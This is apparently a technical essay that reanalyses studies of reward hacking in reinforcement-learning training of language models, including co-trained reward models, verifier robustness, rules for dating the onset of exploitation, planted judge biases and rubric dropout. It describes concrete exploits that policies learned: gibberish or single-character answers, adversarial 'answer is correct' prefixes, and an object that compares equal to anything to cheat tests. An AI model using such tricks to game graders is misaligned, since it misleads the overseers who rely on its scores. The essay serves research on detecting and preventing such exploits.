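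Hong and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each with GRPO for ten passes over 10,000 problems drawn at random from DeepMath, a collection of challenging mathematics problems. The batch size was 512, with 16 rollouts per problem. The KL coefficient was 0.001, the value listed for GRPO in the *Config Explanation* of verl, their training framework.

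With 512 problems per step, one pass over the data takes 19.5 steps and the whole run takes about 195. The fixed-reward run went wrong at step 120, after about six passes. By then the policy had generated nearly 100 answers to each problem, almost a million in total. These figures assume that the batch size counts prompts, as it does in verl according to a guide to its parameters by Li, Yin and colleagues. If it counted rollouts, each step would cover only 32 problems, and the run would be less than halfway through its first pass at step 120.

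### One update of the reward model

In each step of the co-trained run, the policy first answers the problems, VerifyRM scores the answers, and GRPO updates the policy as usual. The program then updates VerifyRM with up to one new pair of answers per problem.

Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 12, and Math-Verify accepts six of the policy's 16 answers. The program picks one of the six at random as the positive example, then asks an assistant model to rewrite it as a plausible solution of similar length that reaches a wrong result, say 15. Math-Verify compares 15 with 12 and rejects the rewritten answer, which becomes the negative example. If Math-Verify had accepted it, the assistant would have tried again. The program then updates VerifyRM to widen the gap between the two answers' scores, using the same pairwise loss that developers use for human preferences. If Math-Verify accepts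 none of the 16 answers, the program can't form a pair and skips the problem.

Math-Verify is a reasonable choice for picking positives because 96 per cent of the answers it accepted on VerifyBench's mathematics questions were right. That figure depends on the benchmark's even mix of right and wrong answers, however. Math-Verify accepted 63 per cent of the right answers and 2.7 per cent of the wrong ones, so if only a tenth of the policy's answers to a hard problem are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls to

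$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.628}{0.1 \times 0.628 + 0.9 \times 0.027} \approx 72\%.$$

A positive chosen for a hard problem is less trustworthy than one for an easy problem. The actual error rate on DeepMath could be lower, because VerifyBench includes some formats that rule-based programs handle badly.

Using the policy's own rejected answers as negatives would be simpler, but Math-Verify's rejections are unreliable. Of the 738 mathematics answers it rejected on VerifyBench, 204 (28 per cent) were right. The assistant model solves most of this problem. If nine in ten of its rewritten answers are wrong, as instructed, then about 96 per cent of those that Math-Verify rejects are wrong, assuming the same error rates. Hong and colleagues used the small model that the policy started from as the assistant, to avoid bringing in outside knowledge.

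VerifyRM was originally trained to score right answers near 1 and wrong answers near 0. The updates use a pairwise loss, which depends only on the gap between two scores, so VerifyRM's average score can drift. This makes the co-trained run's reward curve harder to interpret.

### The reward and accuracy curves

In the fixed-reward run with the Qwen policy, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.6 to about 58 per cent. Around step 120, the mean reward jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy dropped below 52 per cent. Accuracy ended at 29.7 per cent. The run shows the same exploitation, overoptimisation and collapse as Run C in the invented table.

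The fixed reward model had worked before the jump. Its policy reached 58 per cent accuracy, about what the other two runs reached at the end, so a checkpoint saved shortly before step 120 would have been about as good as the others on this benchmark. The comparison between final checkpoints mostly measures the effect of continuing the fixed-reward run for too long.

The reward curve alone should already have raised suspicion. If the policy answers a share $a$ of the training problems correctly, and the reward model accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the mean reward is roughly

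$$\bar r \approx a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Suppose VerifyRM made its errors evenly, accepting 89 per cent of right answers and 11 per cent of wrong ones. A policy that solved half of the problems would get a mean reward of 0.50, and one that solved all of them would get 0.89, so a policy could not reach a mean reward near 1 just by solving problems. Even if the errors are uneven, a mean reward of 0.98 when at most half of the answers are right means that the reward model accepts at least 96 per cent of the wrong ones.

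A small policy is very unlikely to go from solving about half of a set of hard problems to nearly all of them within a few steps, and here the held-out accuracy fell. This argument does not require knowing the policy's exact accuracy on the training problems.

In the co-trained run, the reward stayed around 0.5 throughout, while MATH500 accuracy rose to 58.05 per cent. From the reward curve alone, the policy would seem to have learned nothing. The reward may have stayed flat because VerifyRM became stricter as the policy improved. Or the policy's gains on the training problems may have been too small to see on the plot, since a gain of three or four points in accuracy would raise the mean reward by only about 0.03.

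Hong and colleagues call the level of 0.5 realistic, presumably because it would fit a policy that solves about half of the problems. But the formula gives the same reward for a policy that solves 30 per cent if the reward model accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 31 per cent of wrong ones. The evidence that the run was healthy therefore comes from the accuracy curve. Two other results give some evidence that the scores kept their meaning. VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench barely changed during training, and a version of the co-trained run that converted scores above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0 also trained well. Both results would be unlikely if the whole scale had drifted far.

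A more direct check is to have an independent judge regrade answers to the training problems. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) did this with GPT-4o, using 1,000 randomly chosen training problems at each saved checkpoint. The paper plots the share GPT-4o judged correct, which it calls the oracle reward, next to the training reward. Both curves are on the same scale and concern the same kind of problem, so a gap between them is easier to interpret than a gap between reward on DeepMath and accuracy on MATH500. In a check of 200 answers, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

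### The final scores and their arithmetic

The table gives the Qwen policy's percentage accuracy on all five benchmarks. GSM8K and SVAMP contain elementary word problems, and OlympiadBench and Math Odyssey contain competition problems. The last column gives averages recalculated from the other figures.

| Run | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH500 | Olympiad-Bench | Math Odyssey | Average as printed | Average recalculated |
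|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.10 | 84.60 | 54.63 | 20.17 | 39.33 | 54.93 | 54.57 |
| Rule-based reward | 76.44 | 87.26 | 57.55 | 23.33 | 42.83 | 57.48 | 57.48 |
| Fixed reward model | 30.78 | 72.04 | 29.70 | 1.43 | 11.89 | 38.91 | 29.17 |
| Updated reward model | 77.02 | 87.65 | 58.05 | 23.22 | 44.17 | 58.02 | 58.02 |

Two of the printed averages don't match the benchmark scores. The error for the starting model is small, but the fixed-reward run's scores average 29.17, not the printed 38.91. The average itself is probably the mistake, because a single misprinted benchmark score can't explain the gap. That score would have to be 48.7 points too low, which would put the corrected score above 100 on SVAMP, or higher than in either of the successful runs on GSM8K.

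Hong and colleagues also describe the fall from 54.93 to 38.91 as a 16 per cent relative decrease, but it is a decrease of 16 percentage points, or 29 per cent in relative terms. With the recalculated averages, the policy lost 25.4 points, or 47 per cent of its initial accuracy. The project page repeats both original figures, and in 2026 neither it nor the paper's Hugging Face page carried a correction. The errors understate the collapse, so they don't weaken the main finding, but the recalculated figures are the right ones to quote for the size of the collapse.

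The Llama averages are all correct. Llama's fixed-reward run fell from 38.50 to 24.80 per cent, while the rule-based run reached 42.19 per cent and the co-trained run 42.69 per cent. This second collapse makes it less likely that the first was peculiar to one policy, but it isn't a fully independent replication because both policies trained against the same VerifyRM.

The Qwen policy kept 85 per cent of its initial accuracy on SVAMP but only 42 per cent on GSM8K and 7 per cent on OlympiadBench. It could still solve most of SVAMP's one-step problems, so it evidently hadn't replaced all its answers with nonsense. It may have stopped working through longer problems, but the published analysis of the curves gives no examples of the answers that exploited the reward model, so it's hard to say what the exploit was.

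### The lead over rule-based reward

The abstract presents a gain of 0.54 per cent as evidence that Cooper improves the policy as well as preventing exploitation. This is the difference, in percentage points, between the co-trained and rule-based Qwen runs, and the difference for Llama is 0.50 points. The co-trained run scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, which is mild evidence of a real advantage, but each method was trained only once per policy.

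Hong and colleagues suggest that updating the reward model helps more on complex tasks, citing a lead of 1.34 points on Math Odyssey. Their other results don't fit this. On OlympiadBench, also a set of competition problems, the co-trained Qwen policy was 0.11 points behind the rule-based one, and on Math Odyssey the co-trained Llama policy was 0.04 points behind.

Differences this small can also depend on the program that grades the benchmark. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with both rules and a language model beat one trained with rules alone by 3.2 points when a rule-based program graded the final test. When GPT-4o graded it, the lead shrank to 2.0 points, and on one benchmark, Minerva Math, the order reversed. If a program like Math-Verify graded Hong and colleagues' benchmarks, it could have favoured the updated reward model, whose positive examples all had answers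 in a format that Math-Verify could read. Regrading saved answers with a second method would show whether the half-point lead remains.

The co-trained run also takes more compute than the rule-based one, because it runs and trains VerifyRM and generates a negative example for nearly every problem. For mathematics with short reference answers, the rule-based reward gives almost the same result without this extra compute. Co-training would be more useful where no rule-based verifier exists, but Cooper needs one to choose its positive examples, a dependence that Hong and colleagues list as a limitation.

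### Benchmark accuracy and resistance to exploitation

During the co-trained run, VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed around 89.7 per cent, varying by less than half a point. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that the updates kept the reward model stable. VerifyRM could therefore still grade ordinary answers, an ability a model can lose when it keeps training on a narrow stream of new examples. But the steady accuracy doesn't show that VerifyRM had become harder to exploit.

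The fixed reward model's parameters never changed, so its accuracy on VerifyBench stayed at 89.42 per cent throughout the run, even after the policy had learned to get nearly full marks for wrong answers. The updated model, which was not exploited, scored only 0.3 points higher, a difference of about three of the 1,098 answers. VerifyBench accuracy therefore can't distinguish the exploited model from the unexploited one.

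High benchmark accuracy does not rule out reward hacking, because accuracy is an average over many kinds of answer and a policy needs only one kind that reliably gets a high score. The wrong answers in VerifyBench come from models that had no contact with VerifyRM, so they were not optimized to fool it. Suppose VerifyRM always accepts answers with some odd feature, and one rollout in 10,000 has it. A benchmark of 1,098 similar answers would probably contain no example, but the policy writes 8,192 rollouts per step, so the feature would turn up in more than half of the steps. If the other 15 answers to the same problem scored zero, the answer with the feature would get an advantage of 3.9, and the update would make such answers more likely.

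Huang and colleagues found the same mismatch with a different kind of verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, with a reward in which Math-Verify graded each answer first and a small language model regraded those that Math-Verify rejected. They started with an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second grader, then fine-tuned it. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the second grader's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

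The run with the fine-tuned grader went worse than the run with the original, even though the fine-tuned model was the better grader. After about 450 training iterations, its reward rose sharply above the oracle reward, and accuracy on the test benchmarks collapsed. The policy had learned to submit single characters, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish. With the original grader, the training and oracle rewards stayed close.

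As in Hong and colleagues' experiment, the exploited run performed well before it collapsed. Its best checkpoint averaged 58.1 per cent across six benchmarks, almost the same as the run with the original grader (58.3) and three points better than the run with rules alone. Huang and colleagues' results table reports each run's best checkpoint, so readers would miss the collapse unless they also looked at the curves.

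Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of fake answer, each applied to about 471 problems. The table compares five verifiers. The middle columns show results on ordinary answers, and the last three show the percentage of fake answers each verifier accepted. An adversarial prefix is a sentence such as one claiming that the answer is known to be correct.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Adversarial prefixes | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
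|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B grader | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B grader | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 18.1 |

A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't predict how well it resists attacks. The fine-tuned grader and xVerify-0.5B had the same recall on ordinary answers, but the fine-tuned grader accepted more than a third of the adversarial prefixes and xVerify-0.5B accepted none. General-Verifier had the best results on ordinary answers and was still easy to fool.

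The attack test is a better guide to weakness than benchmark accuracy, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen in training either. Fine-tuning cut the grader's acceptance of gibberish from 20.8 to 10.6 per cent, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits the policy found. The original grader, which accepted twice as much gibberish in the test, survived the training run. Whether a policy discovers a weakness also depends on whether it happens to produce a suitable answer and how reliably that answer works. The test's 13 attacks also cover only weaknesses that somebody has already thought of.

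Huang and colleagues suggest that graders that reason in writing before giving a verdict are more vulnerable than classifiers that output a verdict directly, such as the xVerify models. The table fits this, but the policies also exploited VerifyRM, which is a classifier. Being a classifier may protect against fakes that disrupt a written chain of reasoning, but it evidently doesn't protect against all exploits.

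The answers that the fixed-reward policy wrote after step 120 are known to have fooled the original VerifyRM. If Hong and colleagues saved those answers, they could easily score them again with the updated version to see whether the updates had fixed that weakness. A harder test would be to freeze the updated version at the end of its run and train a new policy against it. If the new policy also collapsed after around 120 steps, the protection must have come from the continuing updates rather than from a more robust reward model.

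### Updating and fresh labels

The co-trained run differs from the fixed-reward run both in updating the reward model and in receiving new information about correctness. At every step of the co-trained run, Math-Verify checks the policy's answers and passes some of its verdicts to the reward model. The fixed-reward run gets no new information about correctness after it starts. By step 120, the co-trained run could have supplied up to 61,440 new pairs, slightly more than the number of answers in VerifyRM's original training set.

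The protection against collapse might therefore come from the extra labels, from the fact that they cover the current policy's answers, or from the updating itself. Math-Verify also checked answers throughout the rule-based run, which didn't collapse either. The results would fit the simple explanation that a run doesn't collapse as long as its answers are continually checked against the reference.

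Other runs could separate these explanations. One run could update VerifyRM at every step using only its original data, to test whether updating alone makes exploitation harder. Another could collect all the new pairs in advance from the starting policy, train VerifyRM on them once, and keep it fixed. If that run stayed stable, the amount of data would matter more than its timing.

Hong and colleagues instead attribute the result to the reward model adapting as the policy changes, which stops exploits from building up. The update procedure doesn't do this directly. If the policy starts to write gibberish that VerifyRM accepts, Math-Verify will reject it, so it can't become a positive example. It can't become a negative example either, because the assistant makes every negative by rewriting an answer that Math-Verify accepted. VerifyRM is therefore never trained on the exploit with the label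 "wrong". If all 16 answers to a problem are exploits, the problem produces no pair, so the updates would stop when they were most needed.

Any protection must therefore be indirect. Each pair contains two similar-looking solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, so the easiest way to tell them apart should be to compare the final result with the reference answer. Training on such pairs could make VerifyRM less sensitive to style and more likely to reject an answer that contains no result. This seems plausible, and it would explain why accuracy on VerifyBench held up.

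The pairs also give VerifyRM a possible shortcut, because the policy writes every positive example and the assistant rewrites every negative one. As training moves the policy's style away from the assistant's, VerifyRM could learn to prefer the policy's style instead of checking the result. Asking for negatives of similar length removes length as a clue, but not other differences in style. The steady VerifyBench score suggests that the shortcut didn't do much harm in about 195 steps, but in a longer run it would be worth testing VerifyRM on wrong answers written by the policy.

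Hong and colleagues converted the co-trained model's scores to 0 or 1 to test whether the co-trained run beat the rule-based one only because its rewards were more finely graded. Its average fell slightly, from 58.02 to 57.86, still above the rule-based run's 57.48. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from updating the reward model. But the differences are tiny, and on MATH500 the converted version scored 57.15, below the rule-based run. Converting the fixed model's scores would have been more informative. When all the scores in a group are near 1, GRPO magnifies the small differences between them, whereas converted scores would all be equal and produce no update. Such a run might have collapsed more slowly, or stopped learning before it did much damage.

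Huang and colleagues' results also count somewhat against the view that a fixed reward model inevitably fails. Their original grader was fixed too, and the run that used it didn't collapse. Math-Verify didn't protect that run, because its rules could only accept more answers and couldn't overrule the grader when it accepted a wrong one. The policy might still have found an exploit with more training, but within the length of that experiment, the choice of fixed grader determined whether the run collapsed.

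### The KL penalty

Hong and colleagues argue that reward exploitation comes from keeping the reward model fixed, not from the choice of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the KL coefficient). All the fixed-reward runs they report used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so these runs can't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have prevented the collapse or delayed it beyond the end of training.

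The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Suppose the policy's KL divergence from the reference averaged 1 per token, so that the reference typically gave the chosen tokens only about a third as much probability as the policy did. The penalty would then add just 0.001 per token to a loss in which the advantages are typically around 1. The coefficient matches the one in verl's documentation, so it may never have been tuned for this experiment.

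It is also somewhat unclear which model the penalty used as its reference. In the iterative procedure in *DeepSeekMath*, an outer loop sets the reference to the current policy, and an inner loop then runs many training steps before the reference changes again. Cooper's description merges the two loops, so the reference is reset at every step. If that description is literally accurate, the penalty would only discourage large moves within one step, and the policy could move a little further from the starting model at each of the 195 steps without being pulled back.

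This may be a slip made in condensing the procedure. In verl's configuration, the policy and the reference share one model path, which suggests that an ordinary run uses the starting model as its reference throughout. Only the code for these runs could confirm that they did the same. With such a small coefficient, the choice of reference probably makes little difference to the result, but it matters to anyone who repeats the experiment with a stronger penalty. If the reference moved with the policy, increasing the coefficient to 0.04 would do little to limit how far the policy moved in total.

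Training length is also a hyperparameter. On MATH500, the fixed-reward run was as accurate as the other two until shortly before step 120, so stopping after five passes over the data instead of ten would apparently have avoided the collapse. Hong and colleagues may mean that no setting can repair the flaw in the reward model itself, which is easier to defend. To test whether settings can keep a policy from exploiting that flaw, one could repeat the fixed-reward run with penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.04, always measuring the penalty from the starting model. If the stronger penalties prevented the collapse, one would then check whether accuracy still reached 58 per cent.

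## Dating the start of reward exploitation

Hong and colleagues could date the collapse of their fixed-reward run to around step 120 from the curves alone, because the reward jumped and accuracy dropped at almost the same moment. Most runs change more gradually, so their dates are less certain. Verma writes in *What Broke & Why* that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302 of one run, but the book's table for that run lists the diagnosis "hacking" at step 1,000, with held-out accuracy down from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

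A policy can also exploit its reward model from the beginning of training, while it is still improving. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the rubric criteria that their weak training judge had newly begun to credit. In the medical run, all three reference judges rejected 39 per cent of these new credits, by weight, in the first interval measured, and 65 per cent by the end. Yet the reference judges' overall score for the policy kept rising until step 250. An onset date therefore means little unless the rule used to choose it is stated, since exploitation first occurred at a very early step but the policy did not stop improving until step 250.

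### Three rules applied to one run

Most published dates come from one of three rules. Under the peak rule, exploitation starts at the step with the highest reference score. Under the gap rule, it starts at the first step where the proxy reward exceeds the reference score by at least a set threshold. Under the share rule, it starts at the first step where at least a set share of rollouts use a known shortcut.

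In the following invented run, both scores go from 0 to 1.

| Step | Proxy reward | Reference score | Gap | Rollouts with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 5% |
| 150 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 12% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 22% |
| 250 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 41% |
| 300 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 68% |

With a gap threshold of 0.10 and a share threshold of 50 per cent, the gap rule dates the onset to step 150, the peak rule to step 200 and the share rule to step 300. The onset also depends on the thresholds. Raising the gap threshold to 0.20 moves the gap rule's onset to step 250, and lowering the share threshold to 25 per cent moves the share rule's onset to step 250 as well.

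The peak rule needs no threshold, and it doesn't depend on how strict the reference judge is. But nobody can recognise a peak until the score has fallen, and noise can easily move it. On 500 problems, the standard error of a difference is 2.3 points, so the scores at steps 150, 200 and 250 would be too close to tell apart. The rule also works badly when the reference score levels off without falling, and it assigns a start date for exploitation even to a run that collapses for an unrelated reason.

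*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks for a step at which the proxy reward rises and the reference score falls. This criterion excludes runs in which both fall together, but it is very sensitive to noise. With the same standard error, measured accuracy would fall about one time in three even if true accuracy had risen by 1 point.

The gap rule has the opposite weakness. If the reference judge scored every answer 0.10 lower, every gap in the table would be 0.10 larger, and the onset would move to step 0. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that the gap depends on the proxy's units and offset, and suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the start. In the invented run, that growth reaches 0.10 at step 150 however strict the judge is. Subtracting the initial gap doesn't help when the two scores have different units, but using a correlation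 does. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on legal questions, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. The correlation stayed near zero for most of the run, which suggests that the proxy was a poor guide throughout but doesn't show when exploitation began.

The share rule doesn't depend on the scale of either score, and anyone can check it by reading the flagged rollouts. Its main limitation is that it would miss a new exploit, because somebody has to know what to count. Thresholds also differ between papers. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses half of the rollouts, while *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) requires a quarter at two evaluations in a row, so that one odd batch doesn't set the date.

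Beigi and colleagues' curves show how much the dates given by the rules can differ in a real run. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter coding model for passing an incomplete set of tests that it could cheat in three known ways, and used the complete set as the reference. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of the incomplete tests and less than 10 per cent of the complete ones. This version of the share rule works without anyone recognising the trick, but it needs a reference score for every rollout.

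The start of reward exploitation in this experiment could reasonably be dated to step 40, 100 or 164. In an example from the paper, the model cheats on a task at step 40 with an object that compares equal to anything. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and eventually fell to 0.12. Hacks reached the 25 per cent threshold only around step 164. Between steps 100 and 164, programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones became more common, and these don't count as hacks.

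The peak rule seems best for choosing which checkpoint to keep, because it follows the quantity that training is supposed to improve. The share rule is better for finding when a particular trick spread. The gap rule is easiest to defend when the two scores differ by a known amount, which an experimenter can arrange by building the bias into the judge.

### An experiment with planted biases

CHERRL, which stands for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL, is an experiment of this kind by Wang, Hao and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether answers follow detailed instructions, and HealthBench. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second copy of the judge looked only for one irrelevant feature, and the policy's reward was

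$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The rubric score alone, $J_{\text{unbiased}}$, served as the reference.

Each of four biases had its own run on each dataset. The lexical bias favoured particular words, such as forms of "empower" on VerInstruct and a "feel free" closing on HealthBench. The tone bias favoured warm closing phrases, the self-praise bias favoured claims that the answer was good, and the format bias favoured a rigid three-part structure.

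Wang and colleagues combined the gap rule with a share rule. Their gap at step $t$ is the average difference between the two rewards over the step's $N_t$ outputs:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(J_{\text{biased}}(t,i) - J_{\text{unbiased}}(t,i)\big).$$

Each difference is either 0 or 0.5, so $G(t)$ is half the share of outputs that received the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means that 20 per cent of outputs received it. Because the gap converts directly to a share, the usual problem with units does not arise.

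The other quantity is the shortcut's prevalence among high-scoring outputs. If $H_t$ is the set of outputs with a biased reward of at least 0.99, and $c(i)$ is 1 when output $i$ matches text patterns for the shortcut, then

$$M(t) = \frac{100}{|H_t|}\sum_{i\in H_t} c(i).$$

This figure can be much higher than the shortcut's share of all outputs. An answer with the bonus needs a score of only 0.49 from the unbiased judge to enter $H_t$, while an answer without it needs 0.99. For example, if a tenth of all answers use the shortcut, and half of those enter $H_t$ along with 5 per cent of the rest, $M(t)$ is 53 per cent.

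Wang and colleagues averaged the gap and prevalence over five-step windows. For each combination of a gap threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and a prevalence threshold (15, 20, 25 or 30 per cent), they found the first step at which both averages had reached their thresholds. They took the most common of the 12 candidate steps as the onset, choosing the earlier step in a tie. The table also gives the range of the candidates and an odds ratio, explained below.

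| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset | Range of candidates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | | |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
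| HealthBench | Format | none | | |

The ranges are at least as useful as the onsets. In the HealthBench lexical run, the shortcut spread so abruptly that all 12 combinations give onsets within 4 steps of each other. In the VerInstruct format run, the onsets span 142 steps, and step 301 is the earliest of several reasonable estimates. The VerInstruct lexical run has a fairly wide range for a different reason. Some answers used the favoured words anyway, so there was no clean baseline for measuring the increase.

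Two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, had no onset. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features in those settings and might have begun to exploit them with more training. An onset of "none" therefore means only that exploitation hadn't begun by the end of the run.

Wang and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires true quality to level off or fall, but the onset rule doesn't check for this. In the six runs with an onset, they report that the unbiased score did level off or fall as the biased reward climbed. However, an onset of 68 means only that a friendly closing phrase had become common by then, not that a reference measure had peaked.

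To check that people could recognise the shortcuts, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the onsets in four runs. They didn't know which training step each answer came from. All five chose the same label for 85 answers, and almost all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as "absent" and "weak". This agreement shows that the shortcuts are identifiable, but it doesn't show that the dates are right, because the reported statistics don't measure how the labels changed from before the onset to after it.

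### Shortcuts that accompany good answers

Wang and colleagues think a shortcut starts sooner if it tends to appear early in training in answers that are good for other reasons. GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, so a closing phrase that often appears with good advice becomes more common even before the extra reward for the phrase itself has much effect.

They measured this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any of the onsets. If $B$ means that an answer has the feature and $T$ that it scores above 0.5 with the unbiased judge,

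$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P(B|T)\,/\,(1-P(B|T))}{P(B|\neg T)\,/\,(1-P(B|\neg T))}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad answers. The ratio of 0.53 for self-praise on VerInstruct would result if, for example, 10 per cent of bad answers and 5.6 per cent of good ones contained self-praise.

Across the six runs, lower ratios mostly go with later onsets (rank correlation −0.83). Exploitation starts last in the two self-praise runs, which have the lowest ratios, and earliest in the three runs with the highest ratios. Of the 720 possible orderings of six onsets, 21 would fit the prediction at least this well, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The runs are also less independent than that calculation assumes, since self-praise and lexical bias each appear twice. Self-praise may also start late for a reason unrelated to the ratio, such as being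 rare at first.

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with smaller and larger bonuses. Their figures don't support their conclusion that the relationship held for every size.

| Bonus | VerInstruct format: onset | Odds ratio | HealthBench lexical: onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 133 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 70 | 0.87 |

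The format shortcut always starts later, so it should always have the lower ratio. It has the lower ratio only with a bonus of 0.5, the size used in the main experiment. When Wang and colleagues calculated the ratios over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the format shortcut had the higher ratio at all three bonus sizes. The lexical ratio also varies by 0.12 between runs that differ only in the bonus, which is more than the 0.05 difference between the two shortcuts in the main experiment. The comparison involves two datasets, which may matter, but the idea is best treated as a plausible hypothesis based on six runs.

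The lexical shortcut spread sooner when the bonus was larger. Its prevalence reached 20 per cent at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 93 with 0.5 and at step 80 with 1.0. The format shortcut reached the same level at about step 170 whatever the bonus, although its official onset moved from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus increased. The onset rule may explain that shift. If the gap thresholds were the same for every bonus, a gap of 0.10 required a third of outputs to earn the bonus when it was 0.3, but only a tenth when it was 1.0. A larger bonus would then make the official onset earlier even if the policy behaved identically.

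The format shortcut also spread unusually slowly. With a bonus of 0.5, the lexical shortcut on HealthBench went from 20 to 60 per cent prevalence in 18 steps, while the format shortcut took 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the small policy had difficulty producing the three-part structure. When they explicitly asked the original Qwen3-4B for each feature 300 times, it succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts for the lexical feature, 98.7 per cent for tone, 95 per cent for self-praise and 66 per cent for format.

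A shortcut that often fails earns the bonus less often, which probably explains part of the delay. But the policy can produce the structure two times in three when asked, so 30 per cent is well below its limit. The structure may also have conflicted with instructions in the prompts, which would have lowered the policy's rubric score.

### Rubric rewards without a planted bias

In ordinary training nobody knows the judge's biases beforehand, so the peak rule is often the only one available. Yang and colleagues used it when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and a stronger Claude model as the reference. On HealthBench's hard questions, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent.

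The gap between the judges widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. With a 20-point threshold, the gap rule would have dated the onset before this widening, only because the reference judge was stricter.

The medical peak is a fairly weak basis for a date. The reference score averaged 28.2 per cent between steps 400 and 600, only 3 points below its highest value, which noise probably inflated. The science run is much clearer. Its reference score peaked at 67.5 per cent near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points at step 600. (All of the late science answers hit the length limit, which could have lowered the score apart from anything else wrong with them.)

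Yang and colleagues suspected that the policy was learning easy ways to satisfy criteria that never changed, such as opening every answer with a summary to look well organised. To counter this, they used rubric dropout, which removes a random part of each rubric at every step. They score all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, since GRPO would otherwise compare answers scored on different criteria. They always use the full rubric for evaluation.

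The main effect was on the decline after the peak.

| Policy and questions | Criteria dropped | Peak reference score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| 8B, medical | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| 8B, medical | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 8B, science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 8B, science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

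All three science runs peaked near step 200, so the peak rule gives them nearly the same onset. By step 600, the run without dropout had fallen 21.5 points from its peak, while the run with half of the criteria dropped had fallen 16.4. Onset dates alone would therefore not show the benefit of dropout. Yang and colleagues also continued the 8B runs without dropout and with 50 per cent dropout to two full passes over the data, and the dropout runs stayed ahead.

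To see why dropout might work, consider one answer's lead over the other answers in its group. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_k$ the difference between the answer's verdict on that criterion and the group's average. If each criterion survives with probability $1-f$, the lead has

$$\text{mean } (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \quad\text{and variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

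Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single heavy criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With half of the criteria dropped, both leads average 2 points, but their standard deviations are 2 and 1. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for an answer that leads on one criterion than for one that leads on several. This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, and Yang and colleagues offer it as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

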